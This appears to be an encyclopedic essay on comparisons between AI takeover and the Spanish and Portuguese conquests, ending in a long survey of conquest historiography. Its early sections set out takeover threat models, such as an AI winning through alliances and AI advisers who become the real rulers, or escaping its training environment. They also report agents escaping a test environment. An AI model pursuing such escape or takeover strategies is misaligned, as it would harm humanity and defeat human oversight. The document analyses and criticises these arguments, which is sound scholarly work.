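# Postcolonial and moral objections to comparing AI risk with colonial conquest

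## How arguments about AI risk use colonial conquest

A conquest analogy is an argument that uses colonial conquest or colonization to make a point about what artificial intelligence could do to humanity. The usual cases are the Spanish wars in the Americas. Between 1519 and 1521, Hernán Cortés and many Indigenous allies brought down Tenochtitlan, the island city of the Mexica, who led what is commonly called the Aztec empire. In 1532, Francisco Pizarro began the conquest of the Inca empire in Peru. Some writers also cite the Portuguese in the Indian Ocean, the British settlement of Australia or the partition of Africa.

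These writers are mostly concerned with AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control over human societies against human wishes. Takeover is one of the main ways AI might pose an existential risk, which is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term prospects. By this definition, a takeover that killed no one would still be an existential catastrophe if humanity permanently lost all say in its own future.

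### The doubt that the analogy answers

No AI has ever taken over a society, so people who debate the possibility rely mostly on theory, small incidents and comparisons. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thinks the theory is close to decisive. On the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), he compared a controllable superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) to a perpetual motion machine, because its safeguards would have to work forever without a single failure. He also said the recent escape of OpenAI's agents from a test environment confirmed a prediction he published in 2012 that AI would break out of any confinement. A skeptic can accept that the agents escaped and still ask how software with no army, no territory and little money could go on to control the world.

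In a short talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Daniel Kokotajlo described the model of conflict that he thinks lies behind this doubt about AI takeover. In this model, the AI starts in a laboratory with very few resources and must become stronger than the rest of the world combined to win, which would require god-like intelligence or god-like technology. People who accept this model but find such powers far-fetched will dismiss takeover as fantasy. Kokotajlo rejects the model and offers sixteenth-century conquerors as counterexamples.

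### Kokotajlo's essay of 2020

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, published on the website of the research group AI Impacts, Kokotajlo (2020) argues that a small force can occasionally conquer large parts of the world quickly. He concludes that takeover by a small AI, in mildly favorable circumstances, is less implausible than people sometimes think.

He says at the start that he is not a historian, that he had not investigated the cases in detail, and that his summaries rely on Wikipedia. He adds that by calling the conquistadors "successful" he means that they achieved their goals, "not that what they achieved was good." He writes in his opening sentence that they enslaved whole regions, and he notes that the Spanish later betrayed their Indigenous allies, violating treaties they had signed.

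In Kokotajlo's account, Cortés landed in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The empire he meant to conquer had several million people, more than 200,000 of them in its capital. He gathered allies who resented Mexica rule and took the emperor hostage in his own palace. He then had to march back to the coast to defeat a Spanish force twice the size of his own, which the governor had sent to arrest him because the expedition was illegal. In 1520 a rising in Tenochtitlan forced him out of the city with heavy losses, and smallpox spread through the country. For the final assault in May 1521, Kokotajlo gives Cortés about 1,000 Spaniards, 16 cannons, 13 boats and between 80,000 and 200,000 allied warriors, against 80,000 to 300,000 defenders with 400 boats. On those figures, the winning side had between 80 and 200 Indigenous warriors for every Spaniard, so the phrase "small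 force" does not describe it well.

Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and an epidemic. He promised peace, then ambushed the emperor at a meeting, ruled through him for some months, killed him, and continued to rule through puppet rulers. One of these, Manco Inca, rebelled and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements before he gave up and retreated. Spanish dominance was not complete until 1572.

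The third conqueror, Afonso de Albuquerque, fought for Portugal. Between 1506 and 1513 he carried out a plan to seize strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand European soldiers, and with local allies. In several battles his enemies had more cannons than he did. Neither plague nor civil war helped him, so his case counts most against the claim that smallpox explains the whole pattern.

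Kokotajlo expected to be accused of cherry-picking. He had not heard of Afonso until the morning he started writing. He guessed from the two Spanish cases that there would be others like them, went looking, and found one. That is some evidence of a pattern, though a search for successes will not find the failures. At the later talk, a listener asked about conquistadors who failed, and Kokotajlo mentioned perhaps half a dozen to a dozen parties that wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. He did not know the full answer for the rest of the world. One success is enough to show that such a conquest can happen, but estimating how likely it is requires counting the failures too.

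Kokotajlo attributes the conquests to both technology and what he calls strategic and diplomatic cunning. Steel, horses and gunpowder gave the Spaniards an edge in Mexico and Peru, but armored men still died and powder ran short. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have taken Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them to use it and left, even though they would have known the country far better. His guess, which he labels non-expert, is that they would have lacked the necessary experience. Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands, Pizarro could learn from Cortés, and the Portuguese had spent more than a century taking ports and building forts around Africa. He rejects the popular legend that the conquered peoples took the invaders for gods.

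The conquerors won, he argues, despite four handicaps, and he draws a lesson about AI from each.

1. They had only a minuscule fraction of the world's resources and power. Cortés landed with about a thousandth of the troops of Tenochtitlan. Since diplomacy did so much of the work, Kokotajlo suggests picturing a takeover less as humans against robots than as humans against other humans with AI advisers, in which the advisers somehow end up as the real rulers.
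2. Their technology and cunning were better than their opponents', but not that much better. An AI might therefore need no swarms of self-replicating machines. Better software for drones, missile defense, cyberwarfare, intelligence analysis and propaganda could do.
3. They had very little data about the world when they began. Cortés had heard rumors of a wealthy empire and learned the rest on the way. An AI that hacked its way out of its training environment, knowing only a few general facts about its makers, might still be dangerous if it learned quickly.
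4. They were disunited. Cortés fought other Spaniards, Pizarro fought a civil war against fellow conquistadors, and Afonso's rivals eventually got him demoted. AI systems in fierce competition with one another might conquer the world all the same.

Readers objected that he had underrated disease. He responded by editing the essay to add a caveat to its main claim: "In times of chaos & disruption, at least." He later withdrew the caveat, writing that after reading "three giant history books on the subject" he now thought his original claims were correct. He has since defended the essay in an exchange with a critic. The second edit doesn't name the books or the findings that changed his mind, so the case of Afonso is the essay's only evidence against the objection about disease.

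In the talk, Kokotajlo instead described takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you." In his model, a conqueror offers a better Schelling point than his rivals, meaning an option that people choose because each expects the others to choose it. The conqueror beats his rivals one at a time, and each victory brings allies for the next battle.

### The stick that kills

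Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence. They draw a very different lesson from the same war. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) tells a parable about Aztec warriors on a beach who see strangers in a big boat. An unreasonably good guesser might say that strangers with better boats may also have better weapons, perhaps a long stick that kills people when the strangers point it at them. A skeptic beside him scorns the idea. He has never seen a gun, so it sounds to him like cheating in a children's game of pretend, and he waits by the shore with his obsidian-bladed sword.

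Yudkowsky and Soares draw the lesson that the less people understand some part of reality, the more a smarter opponent can do to them there that they would have ruled out. They support it with other cases. A military adviser in 1825 who learned that a portal was about to open on the year 2025 could not predict the weapons on the other side, but he should not expect to win. A medieval blacksmith could build a simple refrigerator from blueprints and still be surprised when cold air came out, because he did not know how pressure affects the temperature of a gas. They say humanity is now in the blacksmith's position with biology and, above all, the human brain. They know this will not satisfy the skeptic on the beach, so they also offer a scenario without magic sticks, but they insist that a real adversary would not limit itself to methods humans already understand.

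Kokotajlo's talk and Yudkowsky and Soares's parable give incompatible pictures of the same army. Kokotajlo stressed that the Spaniards mostly fought with swords and that their guns took two minutes to reload, whereas the parable's lesson depends entirely on the gun. Both arguments could still be sound, because Kokotajlo's concerns how small an advantage a conqueror can get by with, and the parable concerns how large an advantage a superintelligence might have. Kokotajlo's argument also relies mostly on alliances, which play no part in the lesson that Yudkowsky and Soares draw.

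Critics have objected to the parables in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, but not for using a real conquest. Grace Byron wrote in The Washington Post that the parables sometimes read like gibberish. She also faulted the book for ignoring racism, but she raised it as one of several reasons to oppose AI development. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) objects that the book offers parables and analogies where a reader would expect evidence. These objections would apply equally to the book's parable about alien birds and the stones in their nests.

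### Guns against sticks, and squirrels

Second-hand accounts say Yampolskiy compares AI's advantage over humanity to colonial conquest, "guns against sticks." In his own recorded words, comparisons with animals are easier to find. He told Konstantin Kisin, in an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, that he frequently uses the example of squirrels versus humans. Squirrels know nothing of guns or traps, he argued, so they could not say how people would kill them all, and humans could not say how a superintelligence would kill humans.

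On The Great Simplification in September 2026, he made the point with examples of human misconduct instead of squirrels or empires. He said that nobody has ever managed to create a safe human, since employees steal data and spouses cheat. Societies cope, he argued, because people have roughly equal power and intelligence, so a group can control an individual, but people would have no such equality with something a million times smarter. Spencer Greenberg, the host of the podcast Clearer Thinking, came closer to the colonial comparison when he recalled encounters between people with guns and people with swords, but he did not name a conquest either.

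The claim that a large enough gap in power decides the outcome therefore does not need the colonial wording. That wording adds something only where the weaker side can negotiate, form alliances or copy the stronger side's weapons, which squirrels cannot do.

### Moctezuma's dilemma

Claire Zabel's *Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts* began with a novel, *Aztec* by Gary Jennings. She read it partly for what it might suggest about AI, though she acknowledges many important disanalogies. She focuses on the position of the emperor Moctezuma II and his advisers before the conquest. They did not know who the Spaniards were, how many more would come, how their weapons worked or what authority they represented.

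Zabel considers several ways the Mexica could have responded. Killing Cortés and his men might have given them more time, or brought worse retribution. Resisting longer might have preserved some dignity or independence, but with catastrophic losses. Allying quickly with the Spanish might have saved lives. The people of Tlaxcala, old enemies of the Mexica, did ally with them and got exemptions from tribute and the right to bear arms, but Zabel leaves open whether these gains harmed other Indigenous groups. The Mexica could also have shown their strength in early skirmishes and then sought peace. She was most struck by how little centuries of hindsight help to settle which option was best. One commenter thought a quick alliance was clearly the robust choice, because the Spanish wanted trade and formal recognition more than total domination. Zabel replied that they wanted gold and forced labor,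 and that the Mexica could not easily have known what the Spanish wanted.

Zabel then compares New Zealand with Australia. British colonization brought violence, dispossession and population collapse to both, but she judges that the Māori kept more of their land, culture and legal standing than Aboriginal Australians did. The Māori had acquired firearms through trade, built sophisticated fortifications, and had leaders with whom the British could sign the Treaty of Waitangi, whereas the British treated Australia as *terra nullius*, nobody's land. Timing also helped the Māori, because the British settled New Zealand about fifty years later, when the treatment of Aboriginal Australians had become an embarrassment in Britain. Zabel concludes that a weaker party should narrow the technological gap fast, coordinate, show how damaging a fight would be without provoking reprisals, and above all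 learn how the opponent's society works.

This is amateur history, as she says herself, and she asks historians to improve on it. But it gives a large place to Indigenous agency, the capacity of Indigenous people to pursue their own aims, including by alliance, war and negotiation. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay written with extensive help from AI, gives it almost none. The essay lists thirteen ways superintelligence could go wrong and matches them with cases from history and nature. Its cases of power asymmetry include Australia, Cortés, Pizarro, the Portuguese and the Scramble for Africa, alongside the Norman conquest of England, invasive rabbits and Otto von Bismarck. From these it concludes that the weaker party generally "effectively loses all agency." The passage on Africa says that European states treated the societies there as raw material for their plans, and that a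 misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with human interests, would treat the whole biosphere the same way.

### Three jobs and three objections

The analogy serves three purposes in these texts. Kokotajlo's essay uses it as evidence that takeover is feasible, so the argument is only as strong as the historical evidence. The parable on the beach and much of Zabel's notes use it to help readers imagine being the weaker side, facing something they cannot yet understand. Fiction can serve this purpose too. The third purpose is moral warning, as when *Precedents for the Unprecedented* predicts that human interests could come to count for as little as those of Indigenous communities did within colonial empires. Stephen Hawking's remark about Columbus, which warned against contact with extraterrestrials, is also of this kind. Such a warning works only if the reader agrees that colonization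 was a grave wrong. Many conquest analogies serve two of these purposes at once, so a rebuttal of one can easily seem to rebut the others.

Postcolonial criticism is scholarship on how colonial rule still shapes knowledge, stories and power. One of its targets is the Eurocentric narrative, a history in which Europeans act and everyone else is only acted upon. Three objections to conquest analogies draw on this scholarship and on moral arguments about using other people's suffering. Critics have published few of these objections against AI arguments; most come from older debates about other subjects.

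- The comparison repeats a Eurocentric narrative that historians have rejected. This attacks the case for feasibility: if a handful of Europeans did not do what the story credits them with, their success is poor evidence for what a small AI could do.
- The comparison uses real atrocities as props for a thought experiment. This attacks the moral warning, which depends on taking the wrong seriously, and it also touches imaginative uses such as the warrior on the beach.
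- The comparison casts Western publics as the next victims and overlooks the living descendants of the colonized. This attacks the invitation to imagine being the weaker side, because some of the people who receive it belong to nations that Europeans did conquer.

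## The story of a few Europeans defeating empires, and why historians reject it

The charge that conquest analogies repeat a Eurocentric narrative draws on work by historians who were disputing older and popular accounts of the sixteenth century, not writing about AI. Jason Dyck (2024), in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, reviews eight recent books on the Spanish invasions and complains that scholars have spent much of five centuries on a "misleading question", how so few Spaniards could beat the armies of huge empires. Anyone who asks it assumes that a small group of Spaniards did the defeating. Dyck prefers to ask how men and women of many ethnic backgrounds, some of them there by force, formed alliances for their own reasons.

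### How the story was made

Cortés wrote the earliest version himself, in letters to Charles V, the king of Spain. Camilla Townsend's *Burying the White Gods* (2003) treats these letters as political constructions, although they are the only surviving documents known to have been written by an eyewitness during the war. Cortés's expedition was illegal, so he needed the king's pardon as well as a reward. Charles could annex only territory that came to him voluntarily or through a just war. Cortés therefore had reason to report that the emperor Moctezuma had sworn loyalty to Charles soon after the Spaniards reached Tenochtitlan. That claim let him describe the Mexica who later fought him as rebels.

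Townsend doubts the most famous episode in these letters for that reason. Cortés claimed that he arrested Moctezuma within about a week of arriving and ruled the empire through him for more than five months, and Kokotajlo's summary of the war follows the same chronology. But some 500 Spaniards were then living among a quarter of a million people, with one translator, and they relied on their hosts for every meal. Cortés had men who could build ships, yet he sent no word that he controlled an empire. Another conquistador, Francisco de Aguilar, described the emperor's clean plates and cups, then seemed to remember that he was supposed to be describing a prisoner. Following the historian Francis Brooks, Townsend places the arrest in April 1520, when a larger Spanish force had landed to seize Cortés and he urgently needed a hostage. A sixteenth-century friar's report that Moctezuma spent eighty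 days in confinement fits that date. If she is right, Cortés mostly invented the months in which a few Spaniards governed Mexico through a captive emperor.

Three centuries later the Romantic historian William Hickling Prescott turned such material into *History of the Conquest of Mexico* (1843) and *History of the Conquest of Peru* (1847). In the tradition that Dyck traces to these books, strong, brave and resourceful European men drive the action. Indigenous people are either barbarous enemies who never had a chance or victims of Spanish cruelty. Writers in this tradition describe Mexica and Inca society, often focusing on the more sensational parts of their religions, but mainly to show readers what sort of warriors the heroes faced. R. Alan Covey, whose history of the fall of the Incas is among the books Dyck reviews, thinks this way of telling the story has outlasted the racial theories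 behind it. He observes that modern writers rarely claim Europeans were a superior race but still dwell on the mismatch between a few Spaniards and tens of thousands of Inca troops. People who write about AI takeover are drawn to the same mismatch.

Accounts that condemn the Spaniards can make the conquered seem just as passive. Bartolomé de las Casas, a Dominican priest who had witnessed the invasion, wrote his *Short Account of the Destruction of the Indies* in 1542. He described Indigenous people as "gentle lambs" on whom the Spaniards fell "like ravening wolves." Yves Winter explains in *Conquest* that Las Casas refused to call the killing a conquest because he thought the word belonged to lawful wars against the enemies of Christianity. The massacres he condemned were real, but his image of lambs leaves out the many Indigenous rulers who, in effect, negotiated with one dangerous power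 against another.

Miguel León-Portilla's *The Broken Spears*, which brought Nahuatl accounts of the war to an international audience in 1962, has a similar weakness. (Nahuatl was the language of the Nahuas, who included both the Mexica and their enemies in Tlaxcala.) Townsend calls the book invaluable for the fear, pain and anger it conveys, but she thinks it traps the Nahuas in a stereotype because it presents statements made at least a generation after the war as plain fact. In one, Moctezuma is so frightened by the approaching "gods" that he wants to run away and hide. None of his close advisers survived to tell the people who wrote this down how he had felt.

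### Other languages, other actors

Historians' view of the conquest began to change in the 1970s, when James Lockhart and others, building on the work of Mexican scholars, turned to documents that Indigenous people had written in their own languages with the Roman alphabet. This research, known as the New Philology, has a serious gap because, according to Townsend, no surviving Indigenous text dates from the war itself or the rest of the 1520s and 1530s. Lockhart reasoned backward from records of the 1550s, including lawsuits and church papers, which show Nahuas going about their business, seeking advantages for their own towns and fitting the newcomers into familiar categories. He thought it very unlikely that the same people had spent the previous twenty-five years in amazement. Townsend calls this evidence circumstantial, but there is no contemporary Indigenous testimony that they were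 amazed, either.

New Conquest History grew out of this work in the 1990s. Its practitioners compare the conquistadors' reports with new archival and Indigenous-language sources, give more attention to the many other participants in the conquest, and study regions outside the centers of the Mexica and Inca empires. Pedro de Alvarado, for example, is traditionally called the conqueror of Guatemala, but Dyck, citing a study by George Lovell, Christopher Lutz and Wendy Kramer, reports that he spent only about six and a half years there between 1523 and 1541. His brother Jorge brought more of the country under Spanish control than Pedro did. Nahuas from Tlaxcala, Tenochtitlan and other cities far outnumbered the Spaniards in these campaigns. The Kaqchikels, a Maya people who first fought beside Alvarado, later rebelled twice against Spanish rule. Lovell, Lutz and Kramer conclude that the conquest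 was as "much (and at times more) an Indigenous enterprise as a Spanish one."

The German historian Stefan Rinke proposes calling the conquest of Mexico the conquest of Tenochtitlan. He sees it as the final stage of a larger war among Mesoamerican peoples in which the Spaniards took part.

### Restall's myths

The best-known work of this school is Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), which began with misconceptions he kept encountering while teaching. Two of the myths, that the conquest was complete and that it destroyed Indigenous societies, concern the aftermath. The other five concern who the conquerors were and why they won.

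Restall rejects the myth of exceptional men, which attributes the conquest to the genius of Columbus, Cortés and Pizarro. He sees them as ordinary adventurers doing what ambitious men of their time did, and he thinks another navigator would have reached America within a decade if Columbus had not. Rinke grants that Cortés was charismatic and good at organizing, but still calls him a "typical representative" of the minor Spanish nobles who went overseas to make their fortunes. The conquistadors were also free agents, not a Spanish army as a second myth holds. Writers described them as royal soldiers only later.

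Restall's third myth is the white conquistador. Many conquistadors were Black Africans, and many more were Indigenous. Some of the Africans were enslaved and others were free, and several became honored conquistadors who married into the colonial aristocracy. Covey finds that Afro-Peruvians and Andean soldiers fought alongside the various Spanish factions in Peru. Rinke adds that no army could have moved without its cooks, porters, spies and canal diggers, and that a number of Spanish women fought. Later storytellers tended to leave such people out. A Mexico News Daily article on Subin's book about men mistaken for gods gives an example. The Florentine Codex, an account of Nahua life and history compiled under the friar Bernardino de Sahagún, contains the claim that the Mexica considered the Africans "soiled gods." Subin writes that this detail vanished from the story, while the white gods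 stayed in it.

The myth of miscommunication explains the defeat as a failure to understand. Its most sophisticated version is Tzvetan Todorov's *The Conquest of America*, which Townsend criticizes at length. Todorov credited the Spanish victory to greater skill with signs and judged the Mexica "inadequate in a situation requiring improvisation." The record of what the Mexica did is evidence against this. Moctezuma had the sea watched after the first Spanish ship appeared in 1517. When Cortés landed, Moctezuma sent painters to record the numbers of men, horses and boats, and his messengers followed the Spaniards from town to town. During the siege, Mexica warriors made extra-long spears to use against horsemen, steered their canoes in zigzags to spoil the gunners' aim, and opened a dike to try to trap the Spaniards on an island. They captured a cannon, realized they had neither the skill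 nor the ammunition to fire it, and sank it in the lake so the Spaniards could never recover it.

Restall's last myth is that European societies were generally superior, whether in writing, technology or culture. The archaeologist David Carballo devotes half of his history of the war to comparing the two sides before they met. He finds that both societies were urban, deeply religious and hierarchical, had writing, markets and warrior cultures, and were building empires out of fractured political units. Covey adds that Incas captured horses and forced Spanish prisoners to make gunpowder.

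The art historian Samuel Edgerton complained in his review of Restall, *Heroics of social climbing cowboys* (Times Higher Education, 2004), that Restall sometimes set up straw men, "comic-book stereotypes" that few living readers would admit to believing. He wrote that earlier revisionists had already dealt with most of them, especially around 1992, the five-hundredth anniversary of Columbus's voyage. He praised Restall's work on Africans and on the Maya but thought he went too far in portraying the conquistadors as commonplace. Edgerton objected that, by the same reasoning, any number of other artists could have painted the Sistine Chapel.

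Edgerton is partly right about the straw men. A college textbook chapter, Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*, still asks how several hundred conquistadors could defeat powerful empires, the question Dyck calls misleading. But its answer lists Indigenous allies and divisions within the empires alongside Spanish boldness, firepower and disease, so its readers do not get a simplistic account. Some of the cruder beliefs do survive outside the classroom. An article in The American Conservative claims that the conquistadors escaped slaughter largely because Aztec warriors competed to capture them rather than kill them. Townsend, citing research by Inga Clendinnen, rejects this. Mexica warriors killed Spaniards whenever they could, by striking them on the back of the skull, which was also how the Mexica executed criminals.

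Restall left the text of his book unchanged for the 2021 edition, but in a new afterword, Dyck reports, he admitted that he had not been skeptical enough of some of his sources. He also regretted the phrase "native allies," because it puts the Spaniards at the center of alliances that local leaders had often formed themselves.

### What Tlaxcala wanted

Tlaxcala, the most important case, first met Cortés with force. In HistoryNet's account, a small party of Tlaxcalans pretended to retreat and drew the Spaniards forward until a hidden army of about 3,000 attacked. The figure is approximate because the conquistadors exaggerated in their reports and contradicted one another. After this brief war, the Tlaxcalans made peace and became the Spaniards' most significant allies.

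Historians give different weight to the reasons Indigenous peoples had for joining the Spaniards. Rinke stresses ambition, saying that peoples such as the Tlaxcalans and the Totonacs found the Spaniards useful for their own political goals. He thinks some Nahuas lived better, at least for a while, after their imperial rulers fell. Townsend stresses fear. Cortés told the king that he had burned more than ten Tlaxcalan villages, one with over 3,000 houses, when no warriors were there to defend them. He wrote that the Tlaxcalans would rather be the king's vassals than see their homes destroyed and their women and children killed. The only source given for this is his own letters, which Townsend distrusts on other matters. Reporting that a people had chosen to become vassals helped Cortés's legal case, as Moctezuma's supposed oath did. But if he were inventing a flattering story, he might have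 left out the undefended villages.

The Tlaxcalans could easily have acted out of both ambition and fear. They already had one powerful enemy and could not risk a second, and an alliance with the Spaniards gave them a chance to be rid of the first. They also kept to the alliance when it went badly. When the Mexica drove the Spaniards out of Tenochtitlan in 1520, between 400 and 600 Spaniards and at least a thousand Tlaxcalans died on the causeways, and Tlaxcala took in the survivors.

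Other peoples were less committed. The people of Xochimilco and some of the Otomí joined the Spanish only after the final assault on Tenochtitlan had begun. When the Mexica then captured and sacrificed forty Spaniards, many of the allies withdrew. They later returned, and the usual explanation is that Nahua priests had promised a great victory within eight days and it did not come. Townsend points out that in Cortés's account the allies return immediately after he mentions that another ship had arrived with powder and crossbows. In either version, the allies were judging who was likely to win, and they could still have decided differently.

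### The Spaniards as gods

The legend that the Mexica took the Spaniards for gods rules out this kind of judgment. Kokotajlo rejects the legend, but it is still widely known, and Townsend's article is the fullest case against it. Francisco López de Gómara, Cortés's former chaplain, was one of the first to print it, in a history published in 1552. He had never been to the Americas. Cortés himself never wrote that anyone took him for a god.

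In the popular version, the Mexica expected the god Quetzalcoatl to return from the east in a particular year of their calendar, and Cortés happened to land that year. Townsend finds several problems with this account. Quetzalcoatl was not especially prominent in Tenochtitlan, and Cholula, where he was prominent, was the only city in the empire to mount a concerted attack on Cortés as he marched inland. In the Florentine Codex, the legend's main source, people greet an earlier explorer, Juan de Grijalva, as Quetzalcoatl in 1518, so the identification did not depend on the year Cortés landed. Susan Gillespie examined every sixteenth-century text that mentions Quetzalcoatl and found that the complete story did not exist until Sahagún edited the Codex in the 1560s.

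Nahua students nonetheless helped write the story down, and Townsend suggests they did so to defend their families' honor. They were the sons and grandsons of Tenochtitlan's priests and nobles, whom others might blame for failing to foresee the invasion. In the story, their forebears read the omens correctly but were paralyzed by the truth. The omens closely resemble passages in Greek and Latin books that the students could read at school.

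The legend has some basis in fact, since Nahuas often called the Spaniards *teotl*, which the Spaniards translated as "god." Nahuas normally named strangers after their city, but nobody knew the Spaniards' city, so they needed another word. Townsend argues that *teotl* also covered powerful or capricious beings and the people who impersonated gods in ceremonies. She relies on a joke told by the conquistador Bernal Díaz. When some local allies wanted help against the Mexica, Cortés sent them Heredia, an old musketeer with a scarred face, one blind eye and a limp, and the local chiefs spread the news that a *teotl* was coming. The joke makes much more sense if the word meant something like a dangerous sorcerer than if it meant a glorious divinity.

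Townsend gives a political explanation, in place of the legend, for Moctezuma's decision to let the Spaniards into his city. Moctezuma had offered tribute to keep them away and had apparently tried at least twice to have them killed. By the time they came near, he knew that they won battles on open ground. His subjects put up with the Mexica in exchange for peace, so a long and bloody battle in sight of the capital could have set off a revolt.

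Davíd Carrasco disputes Townsend's picture of the Mexica. In *Romancing the Scribe*, a review of her later book *Fifth Sun*, he argues that she turns them into practitioners of realpolitik and badly underrates their religion. Mexico, he writes, was "animated by omens, eclipses and gods who returned in physical and symbolic forms." His criticism concerns how far religion shaped Mexica politics in general. His review does not defend the belief that Moctezuma took Cortés for Quetzalcoatl, and a ruler who consulted omens could still assess an enemy's military strength. Restall, in *The Humans Behind the Sacrifice*, liked the book much more and credited it with rescuing the Aztecs from centuries of "colonialist caricature."

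### Steel, horses, ships and disease

Townsend's article rejected only parts of the old story, and she wrote it partly to put technology back at the center. She argues that defeating the Mexica was much harder for the Spaniards than people imagine, but that Cortés "or some other soon-to-follow expedition" would inevitably do it. The Spaniards' opponents could shoot arrows six times as fast as a Spaniard could fire a gun, but metal armor made the Spaniards nearly invulnerable to them. Three horses could turn a desperate fight into a rout. After he was expelled from Tenochtitlan, Cortés campaigned for several weeks before he lost a man.

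Townsend gives even more weight to ships and printing presses. Seven ships with men and supplies arrived in mid-1520 and three more early in 1521, and by that April Cortés had 86 horsemen. In the summer of 1520, about a year before the city fell, the artist Albrecht Dürer admired Mexica goldwork at an exhibition in Brussels. The Mexica could not have sent a comparable expedition to learn about Spain. In their own accounts of the war, they blamed iron and guns for their losses.

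Townsend attributes the gap to the wild plants available to early farmers on different continents, not to greater European intelligence. She takes this explanation from Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel*. Covey, by contrast, treats Diamond's emphasis on technology and disease as part of the nineteenth century's "uncomfortable legacy." In *Progress, Technology, Nature* (2025), Didier Zúñiga raises a similar worry about recent work on the Aztecs, arguing that scholars with anti-colonial aims can still treat Western science and technology as the main way to improve human life. This criticism is about what historians value, so it does not settle whether steel armor stopped arrows.

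Restall's argument was narrower than some of his critics suggest. Even in Edgerton's unfriendly summary for Times Higher Education, Restall does not deny that weapons mattered, but he credits the long steel sword rather than guns or horses. Edgerton agreed about the sword but argued that people without horses had no effective defense against a mounted lancer, whom he compared to a Soviet T-34 tank. Townsend's evidence supports Edgerton on horses but not on the importance of exceptional men, since the conquest can hardly have depended on Cortés's genius if the next expedition would have succeeded anyway.

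Zachary Wingerd (2013), in his review of *A Cultural History of the Atlantic World, 1250–1820*, reports that John Thornton, a historian of Africa and the Atlantic, does not think firearms, horses and steel can account for European conquest, and that he ranks even disease below alliances as a cause. Thornton points out that Africans and Native Americans defeated Europeans on various occasions. He also argues that Europeans could take over a centralized state and rule through its institutions, but that where power was scattered, as on the northern frontier of New Spain, they could win battles and still fail to conquer anyone. The historian Alistair Hennessy gives the conquistadors' skills and technology much more credit, but he too notes that the Aztec and Inca empires fell quickly while nomadic and forest peoples held out for centuries. Since the invaders had much the same equipment in both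 cases, it cannot explain the difference. This is one of Thornton's better arguments, though it does not show how much steel mattered where an empire did fall.

J. C. Sharman, a scholar of international relations, looks at European expansion worldwide and disputes the theory that it resulted from a "military revolution." The theory holds that constant warfare within Europe produced gunpowder weapons, new tactics and stronger states, which enabled Europeans to conquer other continents. A reference entry, *The Military Revolution and European Expansion*, gives the traditional view that Europeans had a significant military advantage over nearly everyone they met. In *Myths of military revolution*, Sharman argues that the supposed elements of the revolution were missing from European expeditions to Asia, Africa and the Americas. Before the Industrial Revolution, most expansion was the work of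 small bands of adventurers and chartered companies. They relied on local allies and, above all, on deference to non-Western powers they had no hope of beating. Jeremy Black (2023), in *Global Military Transformations*, also criticizes the theory, calling it a "facile application" of ideas about modernization.

Sharman's argument is strongest for Asia, where Europeans deferred to the Mughal and Chinese empires. It explains less about Mexico and Peru, because Cortés and Pizarro did not defer for long and the empires they attacked fell. The London Review Bookshop's summary of his book attributes conquest in the Americas to disease instead. It adds that Europeans dominated the seas partly because land-based powers in other regions cared little about fighting at sea. Townsend doubts that disease decided the war in Mexico, since it also weakened the Spaniards' Indigenous allies. *Why Did Europe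 Conquer the World?* treats disease and gunpowder as the two standard explanations for European conquest and finds that neither fully explains it.

The dispute is far from settled, but it is narrower than it looks. Townsend thinks a Spanish victory was inevitable, but she also thinks the Spaniards would have starved or been crushed without Indigenous allies. She and Thornton therefore agree that a few hundred Europeans did not bring down the Mexica by themselves. They disagree about why so many Indigenous people joined the Spaniards. Townsend thinks they joined because they had seen what Spanish weapons and ships could do, so technology remains the underlying cause. Thornton thinks the alliances matter more than the weapons.

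### Alliances as an excuse

A history with many conquerors can also make the Spaniards look less guilty. In *Conquistadores*, Fernando Cervantes wants readers to judge the invaders more kindly, though his case does not rest mainly on alliances. He places them in the religious culture of late medieval Europe and objects to the view of them as "brutal, genocidal colonists." He argues that modern revulsion often reveals more about Europeans' sense of shame than about the men themselves. In *Uses and Abuses of the Conquista*, Ulises Mejias (2024) replies that this is an attempt to absolve colonizers, which is a very old practice.

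Cervantes and Mejias disagree most clearly about the Requerimiento, a demand for submission that conquistadors had to read aloud before attacking. Cervantes thinks it recognized Indigenous rights to some extent, while Mejias calls it a deceitful way to present theft and violence as lawful. Mejias has the stronger case, because the text was in Spanish, which its audience did not understand, and Winter notes that conquistadors often read it at night to sleeping villages.

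Dyck is fairer to Cervantes than Mejias is. He acknowledges that Cervantes describes "unspeakable" cruelty, and he agrees that a few hundred sixteenth-century Iberians cannot be blamed for every problem in Latin America today. But he lists what the book plays down, including how slave-taking helped drive the early expeditions and the sexual exploitation that accompanied conquest. He also rejects Cervantes's claim that the conquistadors transformed Europe's view of the world "more or less through their own agency," because their guides, translators, porters and allies had made that change possible. Here Cervantes's lenient view of the conquistadors leaves out the same people as the old heroic story.

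The Mexican historian Federico Navarrete goes to the other extreme. In Mejias's slightly simplified summary, Navarrete's answer in *¿Quién conquistó México?* (*Who Conquered Mexico?*) is that Mexicans conquered themselves. Cortés could not have won without the Tlaxcalans or without Malintzin, the enslaved Indigenous woman who interpreted for him, and Navarrete counts everyone who allied with the Spaniards as in some sense a victor. He is aware that the Mexican state used such claims to treat Indigenous people as the descendants of traitors, while making itself sole heir to the victims of the conquest. The accusation of treason makes little sense for 1519, because the Tlaxcalans owed the Mexica no loyalty and Nahuatl had no word for "Indian."

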